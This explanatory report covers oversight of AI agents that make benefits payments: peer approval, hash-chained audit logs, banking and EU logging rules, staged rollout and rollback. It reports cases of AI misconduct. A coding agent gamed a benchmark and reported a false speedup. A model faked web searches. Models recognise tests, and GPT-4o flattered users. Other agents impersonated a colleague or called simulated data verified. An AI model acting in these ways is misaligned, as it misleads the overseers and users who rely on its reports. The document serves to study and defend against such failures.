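Amazon answered that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same result. The interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their spending, in one of the company's 39 geographic regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon calls the interruption brief but does not give its length. It does not deny that an AI tool was involved, but The Decoder reports that it called this "a coincidence".

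The two sides also disagree about whether a second event affected AWS. Amazon calls the claim "entirely false", while the newspaper quotes the company as saying that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements can be true if something failed internally.

The accounts agree that an engineer had broader permissions than expected and that nobody else had to approve the change, which matters more for change control than whether Kiro or its operator was to blame. Amazon has since added safeguards that include mandatory peer review for access to production systems, which supports the newspaper's account that no second approval was required. Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, but if the engineer who gave it the task also answers the request, only one person has considered the change.

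### Who approves when AI writes the code

The same applies to any code that an agent writes. An engineer who asks an agent for a change is one of the change's authors, so someone else should approve it. The volume of code makes this difficult. If coding agents let each engineer contribute 45 times as much code a day, a colleague who used to read an engineer's daily output in ten minutes would now need seven and a half hours.

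No one can keep reading all of the code an AI writes and also do their own work. Another model can read all of it, but may miss the same errors as the model that wrote it. Its approval is therefore a useful test, but does not adequately replace review by a second person.

The benefits agency could reserve human approval for the changes that could do the most damage, including those to permissions, payment limits, the gates' rules, the log and the release process. If its agents write 400 changes a week and 12 of them touch those parts, two reviewers can spend an hour or more on each. Automated tests and AI review would cover the other 388. The repository should sort changes by the files they alter, because an author's description of a change as minor may be mistaken or dishonest.

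A framework for bank examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, supports sorting by consequence. It suggests that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. This approach still leaves a gap, because a harmless-looking change elsewhere can alter what reaches the payer. For instance, a new way of rounding wages changes no permissions but affects every payment. The agency can reduce that gap by involving a person in any change that alters test outcomes, whichever file it is in.

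Mandatory approval also delays urgent repairs. If the agent starts overpaying at midnight, the engineer on duty should not have to wake a colleague before stopping it. She could have standing permission to reduce the agent's access or reinstall an earlier signed release, neither of which introduces new behaviour. A colleague would review her decision the next morning. Any change that introduces new behaviour, however urgent, would still need a second person's approval.

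### What a record must hold

When a tenant disputes a payment, the agency needs to establish what the agent did. With an ordinary program, an engineer can often run the same version on the same input and watch it repeat the error. A language model may answer differently the second time. When Yang had three Claude judges reassess about 100 actions one at a time instead of in batches of ten, only 84% to 90% of the verdicts stayed the same. The agency therefore has to save the original output, along with everything that could have shaped it:

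- the time, a sequence number and the claim number
- the model version that the harness requested, the version that answered, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is
- the signed manifest then in force, with copies of the prompt, tools and rules it lists
- all the text that the model received, including retrieved documents, memory notes and anything the harness added
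- the model's full output, with each tool call and the tool's reply
- each gate's verdict and, where a person approved the action, who it was and what they had in front of them
- the chain of authority from the person or rule that started the task to the credential that made the payment
- the bank's confirmation of what it actually paid

A caseworker may start a task that a planning agent passes to a second agent, which calls a tool. Tallam points out that existing access-control software typically reduces this chain of authority to one member, usually the most recent caller. The agency's log would then show that the payer made a payment, but not who started the task. Tallam proposes recording the whole chain, with each step holding less authority than the one before. In tests of the core software, the records allowed a full reconstruction of the chain in every trial, but Tallam has not yet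 tested the complete design with live agents.

Storage is cheap enough to keep the full text of every model call. If each of 50,000 claims takes five calls and each call produces 40 kilobytes of text, a payment round adds about 10 gigabytes. Privacy is the harder problem, because the log contains every claimant's wages and letters. Saving only a hash of the text would protect this information, but nobody could then recover the model's input.

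### The hash chain and its limits

An intruder, or an embarrassed employee, might alter the record afterwards. A tamper-evident log makes this detectable by linking each record to all the earlier ones:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ record_i)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any input into a 256-bit fingerprint. Changing one character of the input gives a very different fingerprint, and nobody has published a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. The symbol ‖ means joining two pieces of text end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0, and each new fingerprint, h_i, depends on the new record and the previous fingerprint.

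Suppose record 2 shows a payment of £2,000 and an intruder changes it to £200. An auditor who recomputes the chain gets a different h_2 from the stored one. If the intruder replaces the stored h_2 as well, h_3 no longer matches, because the log computed it from the old h_2. To hide the change, the intruder has to recompute every later fingerprint in the log.

An ordinary computer can recalculate the fingerprints for a million records in seconds, so the chain alone gives little protection against someone who can rewrite the whole file. It becomes effective when the agency regularly sends the latest fingerprint to an outside body, such as its auditor. If the agency does this every hour, on the hour, an intruder who breaks in at 10:40 can rewrite or delete the records made since 10:00 unnoticed, but if they change any earlier record, the fingerprints won't match the auditor's copies. The hourly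 copies also show which hour the altered record comes from.

The agency can also delete a claimant's documents when the law requires it, without breaking the chain, if it keeps them in a separate store and puts only their fingerprints in the log. It should add a random value to each document before computing the fingerprint, and delete that value along with the document. Otherwise, someone could guess a short entry, such as a monthly wage, and test the guess against the fingerprint.

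An intact chain proves only that nobody has altered the records since the log received them, not that the records were true. If the harness records the wrong amount, the chain will still be intact. The model name in each reply is also supplied by the provider, and the agency has no independent way to confirm it.

The agency also cannot tell from the log alone whether it is complete. Sequence numbers reveal a deleted record, but an action that bypasses the harness never gets a number. The agency therefore has to compare the log with a source that the agent does not control. If the bank statement lists 50,003 payments and the log holds 50,000, three payments were made outside the harness.

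The log also cannot show whether a thief was using a valid credential, or whether the model's written reasoning produced the action. Even a perfect record of a wrongly refused claim does not correct the refusal.

### American guidance on bank models

Banks have managed the risks of their statistical models under written guidance for years. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators on 17 April, replaced the 2011 American guidance, SR 11-7, which many descriptions of good practice still cite.

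Several of its principles suit the benefits agency. A bank keeps an inventory of its models, documents them, tests them before first use and monitors them afterwards. If it urgently needs to use a model before testing is complete, it pays more attention to the model's limitations and considers restricting its use. The guidance also describes "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to bring about changes. Requiring influence goes further than barring an author from approving her own work, because a junior colleague may be formally independent and still feel unable to refuse approval.

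However, a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are new and changing quickly. Banks are supposed to determine the controls for these systems through their general risk management. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced in April that the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Even for the models it covers, the guidance is not enforceable, although regulators can act against illegal or unsafe practices that result from poor control of models. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

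The OCC published its framework for examiners on 4 November. Following a recent executive order, the framework uses the term "Super Intelligence" for what earlier documents called artificial intelligence. It covers agents, and its sixteen components include documentation and auditability. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework suggests that, before deployment and after any material change, a bank may document what an agent is for, which data and systems it can reach, what it can do, and when a person must review or suspend it. The framework also notes that a provider may update a model continuously, which a fixed yearly test would miss.

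The word "may" is important because, as the law firm explains, the framework creates no requirements for banks. An American bank whose agent makes payments must still obey the ordinary laws on payments and sound management, but neither document requires it to record which model version approved a transfer.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The European Union has binding rules that do not apply yet. Article 12 of its AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a "substantial modification", and must support monitoring once the system is in use.

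*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed these duties. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which concerns products already subject to EU safety law. The law firm Steptoe gives the same dates and advises organisations to use the extra time to prepare. Annex III includes decisions on eligibility for essential public benefits, so a benefits agency in an EU country would probably have to comply by December 2027.

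Under Article 19, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, providers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the documents that financial-services law already requires. Six months may be too short for housing support, because a tenant might challenge a refusal after that.

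The duties also leave much of the design to the organisation. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record, and recommends deciding this from a risk assessment and the system's purpose. Article 12 does not require a tamper-evident log, so a system could record events automatically in a plain text file that its administrators can edit. But a log that left out the version of the model that answered could hardly help anyone identify a substantial modification.

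## Staged deployment: what a trial can and cannot show

An audit record helps the benefits agency find out what went wrong after a payment has left. Staged deployment aims to expose faults earlier, while few payments depend on the new version. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, recommend starting with replay and simulation, followed by shadow mode, a small canary release, and then a gradual release with automated health checks and a tested rollback. The agency could use these stages as follows, with thresholds chosen for illustration:

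| Stage | What the agency measures | What lets the version advance | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | outcomes on past claims with known answers | fewer wrong outcomes than the current version | a kind of error that the current version does not make |
| Simulation | conduct over whole cases with invented claimants, some of them dishonest | no proposal that breaks a payment rule | a successful attack, or an error the team cannot explain |
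| Shadow mode | disagreements with caseworkers on live claims | reviewers who don't know whose answer is whose prefer the new version's at least half the time | disagreements that cluster in one group, such as people paid every four weeks |
| Canary release | wrong payments and complaints on a random 5% of claims | 3,000 checked payments without a serious error | one serious error, or clearly more small ones than in the other 95% |
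| Gradual expansion | the same measures at 20%, 50% and 100%, plus delays at the bank and in the caseworkers' queue | a full payment round at each step without trouble | any of the canary's stop conditions |

The agency should fill in the last two columns before the trial begins, because a team that has spent a month on a new version will otherwise be tempted to explain away that version's errors.

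### Replay and simulation

In a replay, the new version handles cases that an earlier version has already finished. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested how well this predicts a model's behaviour after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write the next answer in place of the old one, and used another model to count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release they repeated the count on live conversations. For types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests built from deliberately difficult prompts.

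The replay predicted actual rates less reliably. For GPT-5.4, its predictions were no better overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as in the previous version. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live system, which engineers can reduce.

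Agents are harder to replay because a new version may open a record that the old one never opened, so the log has no reply to give it. Letting an untested version act freely on live systems would risk the harm the trial is meant to prevent. For about 120,000 runs of OpenAI's coding agent, the researchers used a second model to generate the missing replies. They then gave a third model a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real. At first it picked the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about chance, once the second model could consult the original run, a copy of the code, past tool replies and read-only network services.

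*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a Brazilian bank, uses simulated customers to decide which versions of its card-support agent to test live. An AI judge scores each simulated conversation against a criterion the team chose beforehand. In one round, the baseline version passed customers to human staff unnecessarily in 22.4% of conversations. Three revisions did worse, and a fourth, at 16.0%, went on to a live test. In that test, the share of sessions completed without human help was 4.9 percentage points higher than with the bank's previous agent. This doesn't show how much the simulation helped, because the previous agent was not the baseline version from the simulation.

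The simulated customers also wrote far too much. Customers wrote 50 words or fewer in 89.0% of real conversations, but in only 22.4% of simulated ones. Nubank's simulation also returns a made-up result for any tool call that would change something, so it does not test for delays, side effects or faults in the bank's own systems. At the benefits agency, a simulated bank might confirm every payment immediately, but the real one may take a minute to answer, and an agent never tested with delays may send the payment again.

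### Shadow mode and canary release

In shadow mode, a system runs on real inputs but its outputs have no effect. The new version receives the day's claims, and the agency records its proposals without passing them to the payer. Caseworkers or the existing version decide the claims as usual. The agency can therefore test the new version on current claims, including any unusual letters that arrived that day, without its mistakes affecting any decisions.

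The two answers agree on most claims, so reviewers can concentrate on the disagreements, although they will then miss any error that the caseworker and the new version both make. Shadow mode also doesn't show the consequences of the new version's decisions. If it would have refused a claim that a caseworker approved, the tenant gets her money and never appeals, so the agency doesn't learn whether the refusal would have survived an appeal or whether she would have understood the explanation.

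A canary release has real consequences, but only for a small share of claims. In a round of 50,000 claims, a 5% canary covers 2,500. The 5% should be a random sample, because if the agency chooses its simplest claims, it learns only how the version handles simple claims.

Small canaries detect only large changes. Suppose the old version gets 0.5% of payments wrong, so the agency expects 12 or 13 errors among 2,500. The count will usually fall between about 6 and 19 by chance. If the new version doubles the error rate, the 25 or so errors will probably stand out. A rise of a fifth, to about 15 errors, won't stand out, and the agency would discover it only at a later step with more claims.

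### What 3,000 clean payments support

Suppose the canary ends with no failures at all. If each payment fails independently with probability p, the chance of n clean payments in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln 0.05 / n ≈ 3/n

As in the test of the gates, 3,000 payments without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The agency still can't rule out a version that would average three failures in the next 3,000 payments. Supporting a claim of below 1 in a million takes about three million payments without a failure. At 50,000 payments a month, that would take five years of full operation, or a century with a canary release handling 5% of payments.

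One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. After one failure, a team needs about 4,700 payments rather than 3,000 to support the same claim. The team should set the trial's length beforehand, because extending it after disappointing results gives a bad version extra chances to pass. If engineers fix the fault, they have a new version and the count starts again. The team can use the version records in the audit log to see when to restart it.

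Trying many versions has a similar effect. A version that fails on average once in 1,000 payments has a 37% chance of processing 1,000 without a failure. If coding agents produce ten equally faulty versions in a week, three or four will probably pass such a trial, and the team may release one believing it is an improvement.

The formula also counts only failures that somebody notices. If checkers catch half of the wrong payments, 3,000 payments with no detected errors support only an upper bound of 1 in 500 on the error rate. The 3,000 payments may also amount to far fewer independent trials. If the landlords' letters come in 150 standard formats, used equally often, and the agent's errors depend entirely on the format, the agency has in effect run 150 trials, and its bound is 2%.

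### Why the real risk may be higher

A trial will probably miss a rare disaster. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million has slightly less than a 10% chance of including it. They suggest sampling more of the risky cases and then correcting the estimate for the imbalance. This won't help if a new tool allows a failure that no old conversation could trigger.

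The bound also holds only if next month resembles the trial. A canary run in February, for example, won't show how the system handles rent rises in April. In the ChatGPT data, the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more within a single model version's lifetime than between successive versions, though OpenAI was also changing system prompts during those periods. The researchers concluded that recent conversations may give better forecasts than a long history.

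The assumption fails for attackers, because they decide when to act. Someone with a forged letter that works can see that the agent currently pays at most £200, and wait until the agency raises the limit to £2,000. The canary then ends without incident because the attacker waited. Attacks planted by testers who know the system give better evidence about this risk than any number of honest claims.

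Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, and it labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Failures counted on such recognisable tests cannot bound the failure rate in real use, although a model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily act on it. Replays built from real conversations did much better, with signs of test awareness within a factor of 2.6 of the live rate. Shadow mode shares this advantage because its claims are real, but an agent with memory might notice that none of its payments ever reaches the ledger.

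### Two gaps between a test and the world

Krentsel and colleagues offer a more general explanation of why passing a test doesn't settle how a program will behave. A test compares the program with written requirements, under certain assumptions about the environment. The requirement gap is the difference between those requirements and what people actually want. The model gap is the difference between the assumed environment and the real one. ("Model" here means a description of the environment, not an AI model.)

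In one of their cases, an AI agent had to speed up a key-value store, a database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent reported a sixfold improvement and its program passed every correctness test, but the program did not store the values. The benchmark generated them from a predictable sequence, so the program regenerated them when asked. There was a requirement gap, because nobody had written down that a store must keep whatever its users give it, and a model gap, because real users' data is not predictable like the benchmark's.

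They argue that nobody can certify that either gap is closed in a changing world. People often recognise a requirement only when they see something violate it, and adding detail to a description of the environment doesn't show that the description is complete. A mathematical proof has the same limit, because it covers only the conditions that somebody wrote into it. They make an exception for tightly bounded problems, such as whether a circuit adds two 8-bit numbers correctly.

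After a failure in use, engineers should therefore fix both the program and the requirement, assumption or test that let the failure through, then repeat the stages. The paper relies on selected cases and doesn't measure how many faults staging catches. Two well-documented releases, one of ordinary software and one of an AI model, show how each gap can cause a trial to miss a fault.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

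CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs deep inside Windows to watch for attacks, so a fault in it can crash the whole computer. The company updates Falcon partly through small files of detection rules, which it can send out quickly without changing the program. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed millions of Windows devices (The Hacker News, 2024). In Britain, a records system used by more than half of GP practices went down, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

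CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. A new type of rule had 21 fields, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20 values. In testing, the 21st field always held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never read the missing value. The file of 19 July was the first with a specific entry in that field, which made the program look for a 21st value, read past the end of its data and crash. The tool that checked the file beforehand was also built on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

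CrowdStrike had released four sets of these rules in March and April without trouble. Its preliminary review cites those releases, along with earlier testing and trust in the checking tool, as grounds for releasing the July file. But all four sets had a wildcard in the 21st field, so neither they nor any number of similar releases could show what would happen without one.

CrowdStrike also released the rules without a staged rollout. Sending them to a small group of machines first, known as a canary, would very probably have exposed the fault, because a machine with the rules crashed the next time Windows sent a certain kind of routine notification. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon to be back online. CrowdStrike has since added a canary stage, followed by releases to progressively larger groups, and it waits after each step to collect data. Customers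 can also now choose when and where they receive the rules.

### The flattering GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI ran a small live trial before it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the release.

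The new version generally did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. OpenAI went ahead with the release because of the favourable results, despite the testers' vague objection.

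A larger trial using the same measure would not have helped. People tend to like agreement, so a flattering model scores well on approval however many users take part. The training had the same weakness, because it included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had already said that it focused too much on short-term feedback, which was a requirement gap. Each of the update's main changes had also looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they made the model more sycophantic.

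The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. If OpenAI had limited the update to a small share of users over that weekend, it might have seen the same signs with far fewer people affected. It now treats behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, and has committed to doing so on testers' judgement even when the metrics look good. The benefits agency could adopt this rule by letting any two experienced caseworkers halt an expansion without statistical evidence.

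### More users or more authority

An agency can expand a trial by giving the agent more claims or by giving it more power over each claim. The 3/n bound still applies to more claims of the same kind, but not to new powers. After 50,000 clean payments of up to £200, the agency still hasn't tested a £2,000 payment, for which the typical mistake and the attacker's reward may both be different.

Krentsel and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent that has handled thousands of refunds below $100 should refer its first four-figure refund to a person. They note that the people in charge may not realise they want human approval for large refunds until they see one. Nubank's first card-delivery agent could look up where a customer's card was, and a later version could also change the registered delivery address. The customers might be the same people, but a mistake in the later version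 could send a bank card to the wrong house instead of just giving somebody wrong information.

Each new power should therefore go through its own shadow mode and canary, which also fits the Five Eyes agencies' advice to extend agents' access step by step. The benefits agency might first let the agent propose payments above £200 for a caseworker to release, then let it make them alone for 5% of claims. The agency should not raise the limit and the share of claims in the same week, because if errors then increased, it would not know which change to undo.

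### OpenAI's reviews between stages

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a staged process for its most capable models, with one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. During research, models run in sandboxes with no live internet access, and a separate system can halt their output on command. For staff use, the company adds alignment tests and close monitoring. The monitoring covers all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). At public release, the company adds protections against large-scale misuse.

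The middle stage, internal use by staff, involves fewer people than public release, but staff may give a model more authority than any customer could, such as access to the company's own code. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had revealed new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests from those failures.

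The September guidelines in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extend the idea to training. OpenAI wants a structured safety document before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and hopes these documents will eventually become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. It concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) that several senior managers should review each document, and that any one of them should be able to veto the run. If nobody acknowledges an urgent safety alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

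Giving each reviewer a veto is stricter than a majority vote, and might have given more weight to the objections to GPT-4o. But the reviewers work for the company that wants to release the model, and an outsider cannot tell from the rules how often they will use the veto.

### Delay and the emergency route

Staging costs money and delays improvements. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that stricter security for its research environments had brought "great cost and delays". At the benefits agency, a version that would correct 500 wrong refusals in each round if it handled every claim corrects only 25 while it handles 5% of them. Tenants in the other 475 cases could reasonably object that the caution does not protect them.

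The early stages can save some of this time. Nubank's simulator runs 100 conversations in under ten minutes. The bank spent about 21 days on each version of its older agent and 4.4 days on each version of the new one, which it developed with the simulator. The second team could build on the first one's work, so the simulator probably doesn't account for the whole difference. The agency can also take bigger steps when a version's benefit is large and its errors are easy to correct.

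Security fixes are harder to stage because each day in a canary leaves the other 95% of the system exposed, and attackers may work out the flaw by studying the fix. The engineer on duty can reduce the agent's access immediately, as for any urgent fault. If that would stop essential payments, an emergency release is reasonable when the harm has started or will probably start before the normal stages finish, the fix is small, and engineers have tested how to remove it. A second person should still approve the release.

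Even then, the agency should shorten the canary instead of dropping it. Running the fix on 1% of claims for an hour would catch a fault like CrowdStrike's, which appeared almost at once. It would miss one like GPT-4o's, which took a weekend to become clear, so the agency should still put the fix through the full stages while it is in use.

The greatest risk is that the fast route becomes the usual one. CrowdStrike designed its detection rules for fast release because attackers' methods change quickly, and ordinary updates then went out the same way. An attacker could also invent an emergency to hurry a malicious change past the checks. The agency should therefore limit who can declare an emergency and count how often they do. If a tenth of changes are emergencies, the normal stages are probably too slow, and the agency should speed them up before people stop using them.

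## Reversing what an AI system has done

Suppose a new version of the benefits agency's agent overpays 300 tenants before anyone notices. The engineer on duty reinstalls the previous signed release within minutes, and the overpayments stop. But the tenants still have the money, and the faulty version may have saved notes that the restored version will read. The agency has three separate things to reverse: the model and its configuration, the agent's state (its plans, working text and saved notes), and the agent's effects on the world.

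Restoring one part of a system, such as an agent's state, leaves the other parts as they were. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. If an engineer had restored the agent's state from before the mistake, the agent could have looked again for the real Alex Turner, but the account would have kept its new name.

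### The model and the agent's memory

The model and configuration are usually the easiest to restore, because the signed manifest lists everything in the earlier release. Rollback can still fail if the provider has withdrawn the old model, or if the new version has saved records in a format the old one can't read. Rehearsing the rollback before each release would expose both problems.

Within a single task, the agent's state is only text, and an engineer can cut it back to any earlier point. Notes that outlast the task are harder to remove because other records build on them. If the faulty version wrongly noted that an employer pays weekly, a later summary of that employer's claims may repeat the error, and deleting the note won't correct the summary. The agency should record which version wrote each note and which sources it used, so that an engineer can trace everything that came from a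 bad note.

Few researchers have studied how to reverse what an AI system has done. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it, but only 27 offer any way to roll back decisions that the stored information affected. None reports how often recovery succeeded after corruption, or what resources it required. The survey presents its counts as estimates, not a census. However, most of its search rounds deliberately looked for neglected subjects such as rollback, so the low number is unlikely to be the result of a careless search.

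### When restoring the agent is enough

Restoring an earlier state might seem ideal when an agent has gone wrong without changing anything outside itself. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks. For each run they identified where the error began, whether anything contradicted it, and what could have stopped it.

Restoring the agent's state from just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated the error. In the other four, the error had already spread to the agents' shared state.

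The errors typically began about 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction. One verifying agent, for example, noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it.

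The figures depend on the judgement of Claude, a language model that annotated every run, and nobody has yet checked a sample against human annotators. In the runs that already had a human label for where the error began, Claude's choice was within one step of that label 59% of the time. Whether a restore "would have sufficed" is also a judgement, since nobody reran the agents. None of the errors had consequences outside the agents' own system, so the study can't show how often a restore would be enough for an agent that makes payments, though the share would presumably be lower.

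### Four classes of action

For effects on the world, much depends on the kind of action. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort agents' actions into four classes, which the benefits agency could apply like this:

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless to repeat | doing it again changes nothing | reading a landlord's letter |
| Reversible | an exact opposite exists | adding a proposal to the queue, then withdrawing it |
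| Compensable | a new action offsets the effect, at some cost | sending a letter with the wrong amount, then a correction |
| Irreversible | nothing offsets the effect at an acceptable cost | deleting the only copy of a claimant's evidence |

Zhai and colleagues call the top class idempotent, and their only examples are actions that change nothing, such as reading a file. Engineers generally use the word more broadly, for any action that has the same result whether it is done once or repeated. Marking a claim as approved is idempotent in this broader sense, so it is safe to retry, but someone may still need to reverse it.

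An action's class depends on the system around it. The deletion at PocketOS, for example, would have been reversible if someone had done it through the hosting company's dashboard. The class can also change over time. The agency can withdraw a payment from its own queue, but once the money has left, the agency may need the tenant's cooperation to get it back.

The paper's central claim is that reversibility limits how well an agent can adapt to a change of instructions. If an agent has already sent an email when its user changes the request, a better planner or more capable model cannot unsend it. Designers can reduce this problem only by changing the tools or the order of the work, for example by adding a cancellation function or leaving irreversible steps until last.

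The paper also proposes a reversibility ratio:

ρ = tools in the top two classes / all tools available for the task

An agent with nine tools for reading or drafting and one for paying has a ρ of 0.9. The paper infers that at least 1 − ρ of its actions, here a tenth, will be hard or impossible to undo. This follows only if the agent uses all its tools equally often. The ratio also gives a £2,000 payment the same weight as a letter. The agency would learn more by counting the actions in its audit log by class and amount.

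### The saga, step by step

Garcia-Molina and Salem described the saga in 1987, for database jobs that ran so long that locking every record until the end would have held up everyone else. They divided the job into smaller steps, T₁ to Tₙ, each of which takes effect permanently when it finishes. Each step has a compensation, C₁ to Cₙ, that offsets it. If a step fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order:

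```
completed = empty list
for i = 1 to n:
    run T[i]
    if T[i] succeeded:
        add i to completed
    else:
        for each k in completed, latest first:
            run C[k]
        stop
```

The order matters because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If T₃ fails, the system runs C₂ and then C₁. It doesn't run C₃, because the saga relies on a failed step leaving no changes to undo.

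Suppose the agency's agent approves a claim, pays it and notifies the claimant:

| Step | Compensation | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| T₁: mark the claim approved | C₁: mark it undecided | an entry in the audit log |
| T₂: pay £200 | C₂: recover £200 | a debt, if the claimant has spent the money |
| T₃: send the claimant a letter | C₃: send a correction | whatever she did after reading the first letter |

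If the bank rejects the payment, the agency runs C₁ and nobody outside notices. If the payment succeeds but the letter service is down, the algorithm would take back a correct payment because of a missing letter. The agency should instead retry the letter until it goes out, which engineers call forward recovery. Every step after the payment should therefore be safe to retry.

The hardest case is one in which every step succeeds and an auditor finds the next day that the agent misread a payslip. The agency sends a correction, asks for the £200 back and changes the claim's status, but the claimant has already passed the money to her landlord. The agency can record a debt and collect it over several months, but it cannot return her to her earlier position. Because the payment cannot be undone, before T₂ the agency should complete every check that might stop the claim. It should send the letter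 only after the bank confirms the payment; otherwise it might promise her money that never arrives.

A saga also leaves its intermediate steps visible. Between T₁ and C₁, another office might see the approval and grant the claimant a reduction in local tax, which C₁ would not reverse. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, adapt the saga to groups of agents and accept this weakness. Their system records which operations depend on which others to work out what else needs compensating. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving each task an identifier that follows it into every system it touches. To cancel the task, the software would restore a saved version where a system keeps versions and run a compensation where it doesn't. If several agents write to the same records, the software also has to avoid erasing the other agents' work, which remains an open research problem.

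### Who writes the compensation

The programmer of an ordinary saga knows the steps in advance and can write a compensation for each. An agent chooses its steps as it works, so the compensations have to cover sequences that nobody planned. SagaLLM is one response to this problem. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of agents that repairs faults in cloud services. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) adds a recovery layer that works with existing agent software. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that looks for a way to undo each action before allowing it.

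| Design | Who supplies the compensation | When a person can inspect it |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | engineers, through tools that save the earlier state | the rules beforehand, the actual list of undo steps only after the agent acts |
| SagaLLM | a language model, while turning the plan into code | in the generated code, before it runs |
| RAC | the agent's developer or the tool's maker, or a language model if neither has | beforehand if a person wrote it, otherwise possibly not until something fails |
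| POLAR | a specialist who describes each tool by hand | before each action, as a proposed sequence of undo steps |

STRATUS saves the earlier state of whatever its repair agent changes and adds it to a stack. After a set of up to 20 commands, it checks whether the system's health has worsened, using a weighted count of alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. If it has, an undo agent works back through the stack without using a language model to decide what to reverse. STRATUS refuses actions it cannot undo or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

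If the undo is exact, a failed repair is guaranteed never to leave the system worse than before. In one of the paper's examples, a bad repair raises the severity score from 15 to 30 before the undo returns it to 15. The other agents never see the worsened state, but customers of a real service would. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that actions involving outside systems are difficult to undo exactly.

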